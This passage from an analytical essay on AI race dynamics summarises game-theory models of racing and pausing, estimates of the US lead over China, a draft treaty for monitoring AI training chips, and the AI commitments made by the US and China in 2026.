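Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Suppose V is 100, π is 0.6, D is 200, I is 10 and S is 0. The leader can then expect to lose 30 and the follower 80. Each country would rather deploy than let the other do it, although both would be better off with the 0 they would get if neither deployed. With these numbers, the region runs from a V of about 17 to 150. If D doubles to 400, the upper end rises to about 283, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

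Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country keeps the peace by not striking first, so it has more reason to hold back the more destructive a war would be. Holding back from deploying AI gives a country no such protection if its rival deploys instead.

The pressure increases if a country thinks its rival is more careless. In the same illustration, the advantage of leading over following is 50. If the country believes that the rival's system would have only a 0.4 chance of being aligned, the advantage grows to 90. Tan calls the extra 40 a "saviour premium". He cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have each justified racing by saying that others would do worse, though at most one of their companies can be the most careful.

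The model's weakness is that it compares leading only with following, so it assumes somebody will deploy. Tan accepts this and says his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose beforehand whether to cooperate, and mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats ruin as worse than losing to a rival, and goes further by finding that above a certain level of risk a country does best to pause even if the other keeps racing. This result makes sense if a second racer adds to the danger, for instance by pushing the leader to skip tests.

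Whether the size of the danger matters thus depends on what each government expects the other to do. Warnings about catastrophe could persuade both to stop if each thinks the other might hold back, but they change nothing if each is certain that the other will deploy.

Tan proposes two ways to shrink the region. The first is to require a leader to post a deposit before deploying, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. A deposit of 2D, twice one country's loss, would make the leader wait until deployment was worthwhile for both countries together. Tan admits that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help. The second is a treaty that guarantees the follower a share of the benefits. In the illustration, a share of about 47 per cent would have the same effect as the full deposit.

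Verification helps too, but mostly early in the race. If inspectors confirm that the rival is years from success, the leader can take its time. Near the end, however, a country that learns it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan therefore wants governments to combine verification with a promise to share the benefits.

He also predicts that a limited disaster would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would remain. The events of 2026 fit this prediction only partly. After the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace, but the steps Anthropic has taken, such as its 14-day waiting period, are small.

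### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement in which both sides slowed down was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what makes such an agreement hard.

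In one model, each of two firms improves its own technology until it chooses to stop, after which it cannot start again. A firm earns more as its technology improves and less as its rival's does. Every advance by the leading firm also risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

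Suppose another year of progress would raise a firm's profits by 5 per cent because its product got better, and by a further 10 per cent because it took customers from an equally advanced rival, and that the risk grows as the technology improves. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both will stop by the time another year of progress carries a risk of about 15 per cent, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and want to stop too. If they could not take customers from each other, they would stop at 5 per cent. The firms count only their own lost profits, so the public would want them to stop much earlier.

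The result changes if each firm is slow to learn what the other is doing. A firm that stops then falls behind for months while the danger continues, and both firms may race until a disaster happens. Faster detection prevents this, but it gives each firm a reason to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome also depends on trust, meaning how confident each firm is that its rival is not a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, the firms always race to ruin. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to ruin, depending on what each expects. If it is high, two sensible firms almost never race forever. At moderate trust, somewhat better monitoring can do harm, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

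A real developer could restart after stopping, so stopping first is less dangerous than in the model. This favours Irving's proposal that one company pause and see who follows, but it also gives rivals less reason to believe the company will stay stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh mention related work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who add market structure to an older model of how much safety developers give up for speed. Developers in that kind of model choose only once, so it cannot address whether a firm would see its rival stop and respond.

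### The American lead over China

An American company's nearest rivals are other American companies, and a law that slowed them all would address that competition. Amodei wants such a law but opposes a pause because, he says, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The strength of this objection depends on how long the pause would last and how quickly China could catch up.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies rely on American discoveries and train their models on the outputs of American ones. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On either estimate, s could be close to zero for a three-month pause and, unless China also held back, close to one for a five-year pause.

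This is why the AI Futures Project thinks a safe slowdown needs an international agreement. Lifland expects that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, and the American lead is much shorter than that. The project estimates that the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, whereas an international agreement could gain it years, perhaps decades. The agreement would eventually have to cover more than two countries. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

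The project still favours slowing down at home before there is an agreement. China might follow, and if it did not, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from determined foreign governments, so if they race, they might build a superhuman system that China then steals. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States further ahead when it mattered most.

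It is unclear whether China would refuse a slowdown. In public, Xi Jinping has sounded more willing to accept one than Donald Trump. At their November meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This is weak evidence that China would accept a slowdown, because a country that is behind benefits when the country ahead slows down, and Xi has not publicly offered to limit what Chinese companies build. But Amodei's objection also rests on a guess about what China would do, which negotiators could test, as Lifland proposes.

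### Finding and watching the chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is one attempt at an agreement that governments could enforce without trusting each other. A council would run it, with the United States and China as its first members. The treaty's limits on training runs depend on companies needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips to build the most advanced systems.

The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. That many chips would need about five years to complete a training run at the treaty's upper limit. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the few factories that can make them. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models, which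 the treaty allows, or training new ones. At first they would need physical access, but devices built into the chips might later do some of this checking.

The hardest part is finding chips that companies and governments already own. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. Krueger's team thinks governments could control more than 99.9 per cent of existing training chips. If there were ten million, the remaining 0.1 per cent would be 10,000, and within a year those could do more than a hundred times the computation the treaty allows in a single training run. Each government would suspect the other of hiding some, so voluntary declarations would not be enough.

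Research is even harder to monitor, since electricity use does not reveal that someone has found a better algorithm. Algorithms can also improve by a large amount at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress.

Scher and colleagues hoped to monitor research by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, because in November 2025 only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the necessary skills. Interviews reveal less now that AI leads some of the research, as Claude does at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, governments would need more intrusive controls on how people use AI as well as how they train it.

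A country could also break the treaty openly. Because the treaty leaves chips in use, that country might build a dangerous system before others could respond. If governments had instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to leave chips in use to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They would rely on sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action to disrupt the country's AI project.

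Their conditions for resuming are demanding. Researchers might need a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues also describe a worse end to the halt, in which leaders abandon the treaty and race because they fear a secret project. The AI Futures Project warns that an overhang of chips from the halt could make such a race extremely fast.

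### What Washington and Beijing have said

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments put their commitments on AI in writing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) list the same two: to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side. The main difference is that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Neither passage limits what anyone may build or mentions inspections.

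The outcome of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is less certain. In China's written account, published in Russian in Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said the two countries should prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control, but this was his view rather than a joint commitment. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it.

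The most specific claim came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in a television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

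Even if both countries kept such a promise, it would restrict how they use AI in war but not how fast they develop it, so it would do little to reduce s. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

The September commitments could still be useful as a first stage. Scher and colleagues expect a full treaty to follow smaller confidence-building steps, as earlier arms agreements did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop safely only if they trust each other and learn quickly when the other has stopped. A dialogue might build some trust, but an incident channel covers only accidents, so a government couldn't use it to learn whether its rival is still training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
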